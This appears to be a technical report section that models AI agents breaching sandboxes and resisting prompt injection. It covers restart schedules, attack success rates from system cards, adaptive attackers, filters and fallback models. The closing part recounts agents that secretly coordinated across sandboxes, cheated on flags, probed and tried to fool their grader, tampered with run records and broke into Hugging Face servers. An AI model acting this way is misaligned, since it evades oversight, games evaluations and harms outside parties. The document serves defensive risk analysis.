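Suppose four of 100 attempts succeed at step 20, six more at step 40 and two more at step 80, while the other 88 never succeed. The last column shows the result for an agent that has 800 steps in total and restarts whenever it reaches the cap.

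| Step cap | Successes per 100 attempts | Steps per success | Chance of a breach within 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | no successes | 0% |
| 20 | 4 | 500 | 80% |
| 40 | 10 | 392 | 88% |
| 80 | 12 | 627 | 72% |
| 160 | 12 | 1,213 | 47% |
| 800 | 12 | 5,907 | 12% |

As attempts get longer, the cost falls at first because very short attempts rarely or never succeed. It rises again once most of the extra steps go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found the same pattern on their difficult tasks, and suggest the attempt length with the lowest cost as a guide for testers who want to measure a model's abilities without overspending.

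If restarts are unlimited, the lowest point is close to the worst choice for a safety limit. In the table, the agent has its best chance with a cap of 40 steps. An attacker also gets the most breaches for their money at the cap that saves a tester the most.

The lowest cost per success, L, is still useful for setting a limit on total spending. Since A(t) is at most t, and A(t)/F(t) is at least L, the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds is at most t/L. The chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds is no more than the sum of their chances. An agent's chance of a breach is therefore at most B/L, however it divides a total budget B into independent attempts. If L is $1,000, a total budget of $50 keeps that chance at or below 5%.

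That bound is only as accurate as the estimate of L, which can easily be too high. In Irregular's network task, the successful runs cost an average of $7.15, while many failures presumably ran to the 1,000-turn limit. If every success came within the first $10, capping each run at $10 would reduce the cost per success from $965 to about $240 or less. A tester who tries only one cap may therefore overestimate the cost of a breach.

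If none of the n runs succeeded, the cost per success is undefined. But the rule of three still puts p below about 3/n, so the cost per success is at least about a third of the total spent. Irregular points out that a task unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. The rule gives a lower bound of about $3,300 per success for the first task and about 67 cents for the second.

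Averaging over many tasks can also misidentify the run length that needs the fewest steps per success. *Gym-Anything* (2026) reports how often Gemini 3 Flash completed a set of long computer tasks under different step caps. Runs averaging 50 steps passed 2% of the time, those averaging about 200 steps passed 6.5%, and those averaging about 1,300 steps passed 11.5%, which works out to about 2,500, 3,100 and 11,300 steps per success. The shortest runs used the fewest steps per success, but they probably succeed repeatedly on the same few easy tasks. The paper suggests that most of the tasks need over 100 steps, so repeating 50-step runs would never solve them.

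Testers usually calculate the whole curve from long runs, as in the container tests, but METR (2026) notes that an agent's strategy can depend on how much time it expects to have. An agent that knows it has ten steps may skip the careful exploration it would do with a thousand, which could raise or lower its early success rate.

Irregular also warns that cost matters less when failure has consequences. If a failed attempt alerts the defenders or closes the route, an attacker can't make more attempts at the same cost.

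### When to restart

In *Optimal speedup of Las Vegas algorithms* (1993), Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman studied the same choice for programs that always give a correct answer but take a random amount of time. Such a program may finish quickly on one run and take extremely long on the next, so stopping it and starting again can save time.

They proved that if F is known, the best strategy is to restart at the same cut-off every time, the t that minimises A(t)/F(t). No pattern of varying cut-offs reaches success sooner on average. If the ratio is lowest when t is unlimited, the best strategy is never to restart.

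If every step has the same chance of success, A(t)/F(t) is the same for every cap, so splitting a run makes no difference.

An attacker usually doesn't know F. For that situation, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman devised a universal schedule, in which the lengths of successive runs are

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

The universal schedule follows every two runs of one length with a run of twice that length. The first 15 runs include eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length gets the same total time. One of these lengths is always close to the best cut-off, and the time spent on the others is the overhead of not knowing which. If the best possible strategy takes L steps on average, the universal schedule takes at most a constant times L log L. No schedule that works without knowing F can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

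With ten steps as the unit, the schedule's first 15 runs use 320 steps. If 20% of attempts succeed by step 10, these runs have a 96% chance of at least one success. If success takes 60 steps, only the last run is long enough, so the chance is 50%. An attacker who knew that 60 steps were needed could have made five attempts of that length and had a 97% chance. But the schedule gives at least a 50% chance in both cases without any knowledge of the barrier, whereas ten-step runs cannot succeed if 60 steps are needed.

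A program could also decide during a run whether to continue or start over. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) tests this approach on mathematical proofs. After every 200,000 tokens, the program compares the predicted benefit of continuing with that of a fresh start.

### Moving on to another target

An agent can also move to a different task instead of restarting the same one. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called "Reset and Discard" and compares it with staying on each problem until it is solved. The method makes one attempt at each problem in a pool, discards the solved ones, and then goes through the rest again.

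When p varies, staying in the same sandbox can waste an unlimited number of attempts. In the earlier example, half of the sandboxes have p = 2% and the other half have no flaw. An agent that stays in each sandbox until it succeeds will eventually reach one with no flaw and never leave. If it moves to a new sandbox after every attempt, it needs 100 attempts on average for its first breach.

The same thing happens even when no problem is impossible, if failures follow a power law with an exponent a below 1. The average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem is then infinite. If the pool is large and the agent stays on each problem until it solves it, the number of problems solved grows only as the a-th power of the total attempts. With a = 0.3, ten times as many attempts solve only about twice as many problems. If the agent moves on after each attempt, the number solved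 grows in proportion to the attempts until the easier problems start to run out.

Meir and colleagues prove that, for independent attempts on problems of unknown difficulty, switching problems after every attempt is the best policy at any budget. A failure suggests that a problem is hard, so the next attempt is always more likely to succeed on a problem with fewer failures. They tested this policy, called Reset and Discard, on Brown's recorded attempts at GitHub issues. It solved as many issues as a policy of retrying each issue until it was solved, with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts. Some of that advantage comes from the weak comparison, since few people would keep trying one issue forever.

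This result means that an operator who allows one attempt per sandbox, but doesn't limit the number of sandboxes, forces the agent to use the most efficient way of finding a weak one. To prevent this, the operator has to cap the total number of attempts across all sandboxes.

The proof doesn't cover agents that learn from their failures. It also takes the length of an attempt as given, so it doesn't imply that attempts should be short.

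### Splitting a fixed budget in practice

McFadyen and colleagues tested the choice directly by dividing a fixed number of tokens into one, two, five or ten independent attempts. The table gives averages over six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. A success means at least one correct answer.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One attempt | Ten attempts | Budget at which ten attempts become better |
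|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |

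Splitting helped most on the first two benchmarks, where the model only has to answer a question. On the other three, which require using tools, ten attempts did better than one long run only when each attempt had at least several hundred thousand tokens. Sandbox escapes are more like the tool-use tasks, though the researchers didn't split any cyber runs.

Newer models gained less from splitting one long run into several short attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, although the test had only 12 problems. If this trend continues, limiting the steps in each attempt will block more of what new models can do, but operators who limit only the number of retries will face a growing risk from a single long run.

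Very long runs can still reach a point where a fresh start is better. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on open-ended problems, where solutions are scored rather than passed or failed. They rated the best solution so far on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of D points means odds of 10^(D/400) to 1 of winning a comparison.

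The scale gives an exact benchmark for independent attempts. If one agent makes n attempts and another makes m, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the odds in favour of the first agent are n to m and its lead is 400 log₁₀(n/m) points. Making ten times as many attempts gains 400 points on any problem.

The agents often improved faster than this at first but fell below it in the longest runs. For Kimi K2.7 on a shape-packing problem, the turning point came at 38 million tokens, which suggested dividing 100 million tokens into three attempts. Three attempts beat a single long one by 264 points, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short ones by 355 points, equivalent to winning about 89%. The best length varied by problem, and Liu and colleagues could not predict it from the average curve for a group of problems.

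They suggest that an agent commits to an approach early and finds it harder to abandon as the run goes on. This resembles the case in which attempts succeed by step 10 or not at all. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found a similar slowdown on a machine-learning task. Doubling the length of an attempt from 6 to 12 hours raised the average score from 52.0 to 52.7. The score would have had to rise by about 3.4 points to match the better of two 6-hour attempts.

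A robotics test shows the opposite risk. *SEAR* (2026) compares one long session with three sessions a third as long. The long session does better when a short one would end before the model's typical first success. Kimi-k3 submitted a control program in 68% of its two-hour sessions but only 10% of its 40-minute sessions.

### Caps that trigger a restart

Some agent software restarts automatically when a run hits its step cap, so that the cap itself creates the next attempt. *Glasseek* (2026) works out the effect for agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds within the cap and e the chance that it reaches the cap without finishing. Only the second outcome leads to a restart. With at most K attempts, the chance of success is

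p + pe + pe² + … + pe^(K−1) = p(1 − e^K)/(1 − e)

With p = 40%, e = 20% and six attempts, this comes to 50%. If every failure runs into the cap, e equals 1 − p and the formula becomes the usual 1 − (1 − p)^K. An agent that always gives up before the cap never gets a restart. GPT-5.2, which abandoned most of its failed container runs early, would therefore gain little from restarts, while a more persistent agent would gain a lot.

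In the test reported in *Glasseek*, a small model answered 54.5% of the questions with one attempt of up to 500 turns and 61.6% with up to four restarts. The restarts let the agent use up to 2,500 turns per question, but an operator who looked only at the cap would think it had 500. *Glasseek* recommends a single turn counter that keeps running through every restart.

A shared counter also matters for barriers that seem safe because a breach takes many steps. If saved files carry over from one run to the next, six attempts of ten steps can achieve as much as one attempt of 60 steps.

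## Hijacking agents with hidden instructions

Restart rules and turn counters limit an operator's own software, but an outsider can also push an agent towards a boundary. Agents read web pages, emails and code repositories that anyone may have written. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in such text, hoping that the agent will follow them as if they came from the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the hidden instruction too and, if the attack works, forwards the messages.

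The agent is already inside its sandbox, often with access to private files and permission to act for the user, so the attacker doesn't need an account on the agent's machine or a flaw in the sandbox. Some hijacked agents do harm without crossing any boundary, for instance by deleting files they had permission to edit. Others breach containment because the planted instruction sends them to a file, machine or network that the operator meant to keep from them.

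A prompt injection mainly raises q, the chance that the agent tries, in the earlier formula p = q × s. The agent in the earlier example got past the barrier in 20% of its tries but rarely tried, so it needed about 3,500 runs for even odds of a breach. If a planted instruction gets 5% of the agents that read it to try, with the same 20% success rate, p is 1% per reading and the odds of a breach are even after 69 readings.

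An attempt here is one agent's encounter with one planted text, so a retry cap doesn't limit the number of attempts. A single run that reads 50 planted pages, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a breach, has a 39% chance of at least one breach. An attacker can also make a thousand attempts by sending one email to a thousand inboxes. Those attempts are far from independent, though, because the same text may work in most of the inboxes or fail in all of them, depending on whether it suits the model.

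### Early tests and a public competition

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a hijacking test that repeated each attack 25 times, because a model can respond differently to the same text. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed, so attacks on some tasks must have failed nearly every time. The test used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the result is now mainly of historical interest.

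Many of the attacks in later benchmarks come from people competing for prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by the security company Gray Swan, three AI developers and the British and American government institutes, describes one such competition. Gray Swan reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts over three weeks, against 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. By that standard, 8,648 attempts succeeded, about one in 31.

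Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every attempt on a model had the same chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once within 139 attempts on Opus 4.5, or within eight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But these rates are poor estimates of p for any particular scenario. Contestants can learn from their failures and choose where to spend their time, and the average includes weak attacks as well as the best ones. The rates are also lower because an attack counted as a failure if the agent did the harm without hiding it.

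Gray Swan builds benchmarks from its competitions by keeping the attacks that worked across several models. A single benchmark attempt is therefore usually stronger than a typical attempt in the original competition.

### Success by number of attempts

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on its tests, with each major model. The cards often give attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. After the February 2026 card, VentureBeat noted that OpenAI and Google had published no such figures for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

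The table's first results, for Claude Opus 4.5 on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The desktop results, for an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface, come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios, and the Fable 5.1 card covers a version expanded to 37. The last column applies 1 − (1 − p)^k to the single-attempt rate, p.

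| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Agent Red Teaming | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Agent Red Teaming | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, desktop | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, desktop with safeguards | 9.7% | 200 | 57.1% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 28 scenarios | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
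| Claude Opus 5, 28 scenarios | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, 37 scenarios | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 37 scenarios | 0.1% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The tests in the table differ too much to show a steep improvement from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.1. Opus 5's own result rose from 2.0% to 4.8% between July and September 2026. In between, Gray Swan added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks, and Anthropic began requiring outside testers to keep its blocking classifiers on. These classifiers pass some requests to an older model.

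The success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 varies widely with the test. A single attempt succeeded 0.5% of the time in the competition and 4.7% of the time on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark. In the February card, with extended thinking (a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting), the rate was 0.3% in coding, 6.4% in a web browser and 28.0% on the desktop. The number of attempts needed to hijack Opus 4.5 therefore depends on what the agent is doing and who is attacking it.

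### Easy scenarios and very hard ones

The simple formula overestimates the success rate in every row, as expected when difficulty varies. For Opus 4.5 it is nearly right at ten attempts but far too high at 100, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others. If p were 7.5% in 63% of the scenarios and zero in the rest, the success rates after one, ten and 100 attempts would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly as reported. But a p of 8% in 58% of the scenarios and 0.13% in the rest would fit about as well, giving 4.7%, 33% and 63%. After 1,000 attempts, the success rate would still be 63% with the first mixture but 89% with the second.

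Those Opus 4.5 figures are also in some doubt. Anthropic's February card reports that Gray Swan and Anthropic found and corrected grading problems in the benchmark, and it puts Opus 4.5 at 16.5% after 100 attempts, down from 63%. The corrections may not explain the whole drop, because the new figure covers only instructions hidden in outside data, while earlier cards also reported attacks by users. Either way, the original figures illustrate the arithmetic of repeated attempts better than they measure the model.

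If the desktop test had 14 scenarios, as in Anthropic's later cards, the February percentages match successful attacks in 11 scenarios without safeguards and 8 with them. So without safeguards, three scenarios withstood 200 attempts each, although the average single-attempt rate was 17.8%. If every scenario had that same rate, the chance of a given one withstanding all 200 attempts would be less than one in 10^16. The attacker could also refine its attacks between attempts, which should have pushed the measured rate above the one the formula gives. The three scenarios must have been very different from the other 11, at least for that attacker.

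The Opus 5 card has a more extreme case. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 desktop scenarios and succeeded in 0.54% of them, or 15 out of 2,800. All 15 successes were in the same scenario. The formula predicts at least one success in about 66% of the scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in only 7% of them. If an operator's system resembled the weak scenario, p would be about 7.5%, fourteen times the average, and the chance of a hijacking would reach 50% by the ninth attempt.

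Later, two of 2,800 attempts on the desktop succeeded against Fable 5.1, each in a different scenario. Five attempts succeeded against Opus 5, which was retested for the same card, all in one scenario. Fable 5.1 looks better by the share of attempts that succeeded and worse by the share of scenarios. Anthropic calls both measures "attack success rate" and treats the difference between the two models here as noise.

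The last three rows of the table come closer to the formula, but that doesn't necessarily mean the scenarios in Gray Swan's newer benchmark are more alike in difficulty. With p at 0.2%, 15 attempts are too few for differences in difficulty to affect the average much. Rounding also makes the comparison less precise, because a true rate anywhere from 0.15% to 0.25% would appear as 0.2%, and the formula would then give anything from 2.2% to 3.7%. Most of the successes against Fable 5.1 were again in desktop tasks, where the rate after 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. The overall rate of 1.0% therefore greatly understates the risk for desktop agents.

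Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test it includes, but it also describes the model as more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successors to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 9 November, so the Fable 5.1 figures are for the previous version.

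### Fixed attacks and attackers that learn

Gray Swan's benchmarks use attacks that people wrote beforehand, mostly while working on other models. Anthropic now leaves out models that were targets in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model tend to work better against it. This makes the comparison fairer, but the published rates then describe attackers who have never practised on the model. A real attacker usually can, since anybody can open an account and run the same model.

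Suppose a tester makes 50,000 attempts with fixed attacks and 0.2% succeed. This gives a precise estimate of p, and at that rate three attempts would have only a 0.6% chance of success. An attacker who can revise a failed attack might still usually succeed by the third attempt, because the estimate applies only to fixed attacks.

For an attacker that learns, p has to change from one attempt to the next. If the i-th attempt succeeds with probability p_i once all the earlier ones have failed, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

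1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_k)

This becomes the simple formula when every p_i is the same. Suppose one attacker's p starts at 0.2% and doubles after each failure, while another's stays at 0.2%. The first attacker has a 51% chance of success on the ninth attempt and a 72% chance of at least one success by then. The second has a 1.8% chance of at least one success in nine attempts. Both have the same chance on the first attempt, so a tester who ran a thousand first attempts would learn nothing about how quickly p can rise.

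In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks got past jailbreak and prompt injection defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks.

Anthropic tests its models against Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice. Its results depend heavily on how much practice it has had. The first desktop version never succeeded against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, even at 200 attempts. If that test also had 14 scenarios, it amounted to 2,800 failed attempts, and the rule of three would put the average chance of success per attempt below about 0.11%. Gray Swan then supplied a stronger version, which succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts, more than 160 times that bound. The bound holds only while the attacker stays the same.

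Training the attacker also raised its success rate in coding. The September card reports tests of Opus 5, with thinking on, against an older and a newer version of Shade in the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. The older attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts, and at least once in 27 of the scenarios. The newer one, which had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts, and at least once in all 40 scenarios. With the same model and number of attempts, the average chance of success per attempt, p, was 34 times as high. The newer attacker would have succeeded on the first attempt in most scenarios, so a cap on attempts would have made almost no difference.

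Gray Swan trained the older coding attacker on the 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the new ones. An operator who logs attempts on the current model would therefore see the attacks but miss most of the search that produced them.

Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model, with some justification. Shade trains on the same scenarios it is tested on, whereas real attackers rarely know exactly how their target has set up its agent. Two hundred attempts at one target would also give defenders many chances to notice. According to the February card, the agent in the desktop tests could always find the planted text, and the scenarios were simpler than real work. For all these reasons, success rates outside the laboratory are probably lower. The 90.93% is closer to a worst case for a popular agent product with a standard set-up, which an attacker can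 install and study.

### Filters and fallback models

Anthropic's prompt-injection probes inspect what a tool returns before the agent acts on it and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. In "auto mode", a classifier also blocks dangerous actions, so a successful attack has to get past the model and both filters. If the filters fail independently, their miss rates multiply, so two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%.

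A filter that stops most attacks may still give little protection when the attacker has many attempts. Against the newer coding attacker, the probes cut the success rate on Opus 5 from 90.93% of attempts to 18.21%, so they stopped about four attacks in five. The attacker still succeeded in all 40 scenarios, because it had 200 attempts and, at 18% per attempt, the chance of at least one success exceeds 50% by the fourth. Keeping that chance below 5% over 200 attempts would require a success rate under about 0.026% per attempt. The probes made a visible difference against the older attacker, whose success rate was already much lower, reducing the number of scenarios in which it succeeded from 27 to 11.

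Defenses work best for agents that use a web browser. In the July card, auto mode stopped every attack on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the scenarios with thinking on and 15 with it off. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes the result as a possible turning point but notes that OpenAI said in December that the problem might never be fully solved.

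By the rule of three, 1,290 clean attempts put the average p below about 0.23%. For any one scenario, ten clean attempts only put p below about 26%. Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test. In the September version, which had 110 scenarios, Anthropic developed the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models, so the test doesn't show what would happen if an attacker practised against auto mode itself.

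Safeguards can also give attackers another way in. When Anthropic's classifiers detect risky cybersecurity content, they may redirect the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. In the test with the newer coding attacker, 64% of the requests to Fable 5.1 went to Opus 4.8. The attacker succeeded in 56.87% of all attempts, but in none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those 2,826 may have been easier to resist, since the classifier had already removed the requests it rated most suspicious. Even so, the p that matters to an operator is that of the whole system, including any model that may receive redirected requests.

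The fallback probably also explains why the older attacker did better against Opus 5 in September than in July, when it succeeded in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios. The July test had no fallbacks, but in September 57% of Opus 5's requests went to Opus 4.8.

On Gray Swan's benchmark of fixed attacks, by contrast, the fallback made no measurable difference to Fable 5.1. When Opus 4.8 answered, 1 of 1,653 attacks succeeded (about 0.06%), compared with 4 of 5,471 (about 0.07%) when Fable 5.1 answered. The results may differ because Shade had trained on earlier Claude models, so falling back to one gave it a target more like those it had trained on. In the September browser test of four models, only one attack succeeded against auto mode. It was an attack on Fable 5, and it also succeeded after a fallback to Opus 4.8.

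## Parallel agents that shared their findings: the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart left notes for one another, which gave them the advantage an attacker gains by practising. About 1,200 of them exchanged findings while working on separate tasks, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face.

Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. In the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found during six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They warn that these copies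 made mistakes and may have made the agents' teamwork look more impressive than it was. Neither account gives the exact size of the agents' budgets.

### Tasks with no solution

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a secret string, the "flag". The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's models had made many attempts at the tasks but had never solved 198 of them.

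OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. Each was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox with no internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran an internal research model trained to be persistent, and the rest apparently ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Budgets varied widely, and some let an agent work for days with far more tokens than OpenAI's products allow.

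On an impossible task p is zero, so a bigger budget can't produce a legitimate solution and only gives the agent more time to look for another way to pass. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from the 198 unsolved ones, which make up 22% of the test. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with more reasoning effort were also more likely to join the discussion. A cap on each run would thus have reduced q, the chance that an agent tries to get past a boundary, as well as its chance of succeeding.

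### From a request for help to an attack

Agents had found ways to communicate before. In May, during training, one agent left a note in a shared service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. The note asked for a missing file, and other agents began leaving notes there too. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged related activity, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation could continue. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the service caused an outage. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the service, which also erased the notes.

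However, the research model had been training while the notes were available, and erasing them did not undo that training. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues studied had started about three hours earlier.

Late that evening an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, began using the service as a message board. It eventually concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help where other agents could see it. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Only one agent was needed to start the board, and no more than 6% of the agents ever used it if OpenAI launched at least 20,000.

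On the morning of 10 July an agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, and posted them. Early the next day the same agent discovered a flaw that made a Hugging Face server disclose data. Another agent reproduced the result and posted instructions, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. That afternoon a third agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access on several groups of machines. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

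The investigators counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them joined the attack.

Most agents already had the correct flag by then, because agents on the board had worked out how to get it by cheating. But they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues think the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. A rough classification of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour supports Wijk and colleagues' view, with about 60% mainly interested in the grader and about 30% in solutions or other agents' transcripts. A solution helps only the agents that have that task, but a way to fool the grader would have helped every agent on the board, so they all had a reason to pool their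 findings.

### How the agents pooled their budgets

About ten hours after the founder's first message, an agent arrived with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The founder decided to let it take over the research and sent it a file of notes. The new agent learned from the notes, for example, that someone had already inspected a certain piece of source code, so it did not use tokens to inspect it again. Without the board, the founder's findings would have been lost when its run ended. The handover joined two capped runs into one longer piece of work, much as saved files can turn six short attempts into a long one.

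The successor then became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Many recipients passed parts of their work on to others. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to the successor. To avoid interfering with one another, agents named an owner for a shared resource, asked others to hold off, or invited vetoes. This sometimes worked well, though one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before taking a risky step.

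If the 1,200 agents averaged only 2 million tokens each, they had 2.4 billion in total, 24 times the largest token budget for a single run in the container tests.

Agents were useful even when they had nearly used up their budgets. Some of the board's experiments were likely to crash the agent running them or ruin its chance of passing its task. The successor often appointed a long-running agent as a recruiter to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. An agent about to run out loses little if the experiment goes wrong, and the others can use whatever it learns.

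Suppose an experiment ends the run of the agent that tries it and has a 10% chance of revealing something useful. An isolated agent gains nothing from trying it, because its run will be over before it can use the result. A group that can recruit 22 volunteers has a 90% chance of getting the answer. An agent near the end of a capped run loses little by volunteering, so caps on individual runs keep supplying the group with volunteers.

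Other agents were less willing to sacrifice themselves. One that still had a very large budget worried about forfeiting its own chance and agreed only after others urged it to. Another had proposed a way to gather information about the grader, but abandoned the plan when its turn came because it judged the risk to its task too high.

The other agents could also learn from a failed experiment. On 9 July an agent volunteered for a test that might crash it, announced its plan, and was not heard from again. The others waited, concluded that the damage was permanent, and warned everyone against repeating the test. In the container tests, by contrast, a crash erased everything the agent had learned, so the next attempt could make the same mistake.

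Some findings reached the board after the run that produced them had ended. The grader started only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped, so no agent could observe it directly. A few agents arranged for information about the grading to go to the board automatically. After many failures, one recruited agent, with help from several others, sent back part of the command that started the grader. Later agents used that part to design more precise experiments. Some agents also tampered with the records of their own runs, mostly in small tests.

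At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators were inactive by early that day. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that an outside process stopped them, since the agents had not discussed a shared deadline. Activity then fell sharply, perhaps partly because the agents had found nothing useful about the grader.

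But stopping the agents did not remove what they had found. On 13 July the remaining agents gained administrator access to the package service. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, in a separate evaluation, agents running a different model used material that earlier runs had left in the service to regain that access. These agents had their own budgets, but they started with work that other runs had already done.

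### The arithmetic of sharing

A simple model shows how much sharing can matter. Suppose a breach takes three stages, such as leaving the sandbox, finding a login and getting into another company's servers. Any one worker has a 5% chance of finding the way through each stage. A worker on its own must get through all three, which happens with probability 0.05³, or one in 8,000. By the formula for independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 isolated workers succeeds is

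1 − (1 − 0.05³)^100 ≈ 1.2%

Now suppose that whatever one worker finds, all the others can use. Each stage then has to be found only once, by anyone. At least one of the 100 workers finds a given stage with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, so the chance of getting through all three is

(1 − 0.95^100)³ ≈ 98.2%

More generally, if each of n workers has a chance r of finding each of m stages, the probability of success is 1 − (1 − r^m)^n when they work in isolation and (1 − (1 − r)^n)^m when they share findings. In the table, r is 5% and the number of stages varies.

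| Stages | 100 isolated workers | 100 sharing workers | Isolated workers for even odds | Sharing workers for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 22% | 98.8% | 277 | 24 |
| 3 | 1.2% | 98.2% | 5,545 | 31 |
| 6 | 0.0002% | 96.5% | about 44 million | 44 |

With a single stage, sharing makes no difference. Defenders like to put several barriers in a row because each extra stage multiplies the number of isolated workers needed by about 20. If the workers share their findings, each extra stage adds only a handful of workers.

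Making each stage harder works better against a group that shares its findings than adding stages. If r falls from 5% to 1%, the chance that 100 workers who share findings get through three stages drops from 98% to 25%. Keeping r at 5% and adding three more stages lowers it only to 96.5%.

The comparison between 1.2% and 98% is not quite fair, because the sharing workers also do more work. Of 100 isolated workers, only about five get as far as the second stage, so they make about 105 tries between them. The sharing group can make up to 300, since everyone can work on every stage. To hold the effort roughly equal, let the group have just 100 tries, each at whichever stage it has reached. It then succeeds if at least three tries do, and the chance of that is

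1 − [0.95^100 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99 + 4,950 × 0.05² × 0.95^98] ≈ 88%

So most of the advantage comes from not having to rediscover earlier stages, and only a small part from the extra tries.

The model also assumes that the workers' chances are independent, but copies of one AI model tend to have the same blind spots. If each of the three stages has a one-in-five chance of being beyond all the workers, and the stages are unrelated, the group can succeed at most 0.8³, or 51%, of the time, no matter how many workers it has.

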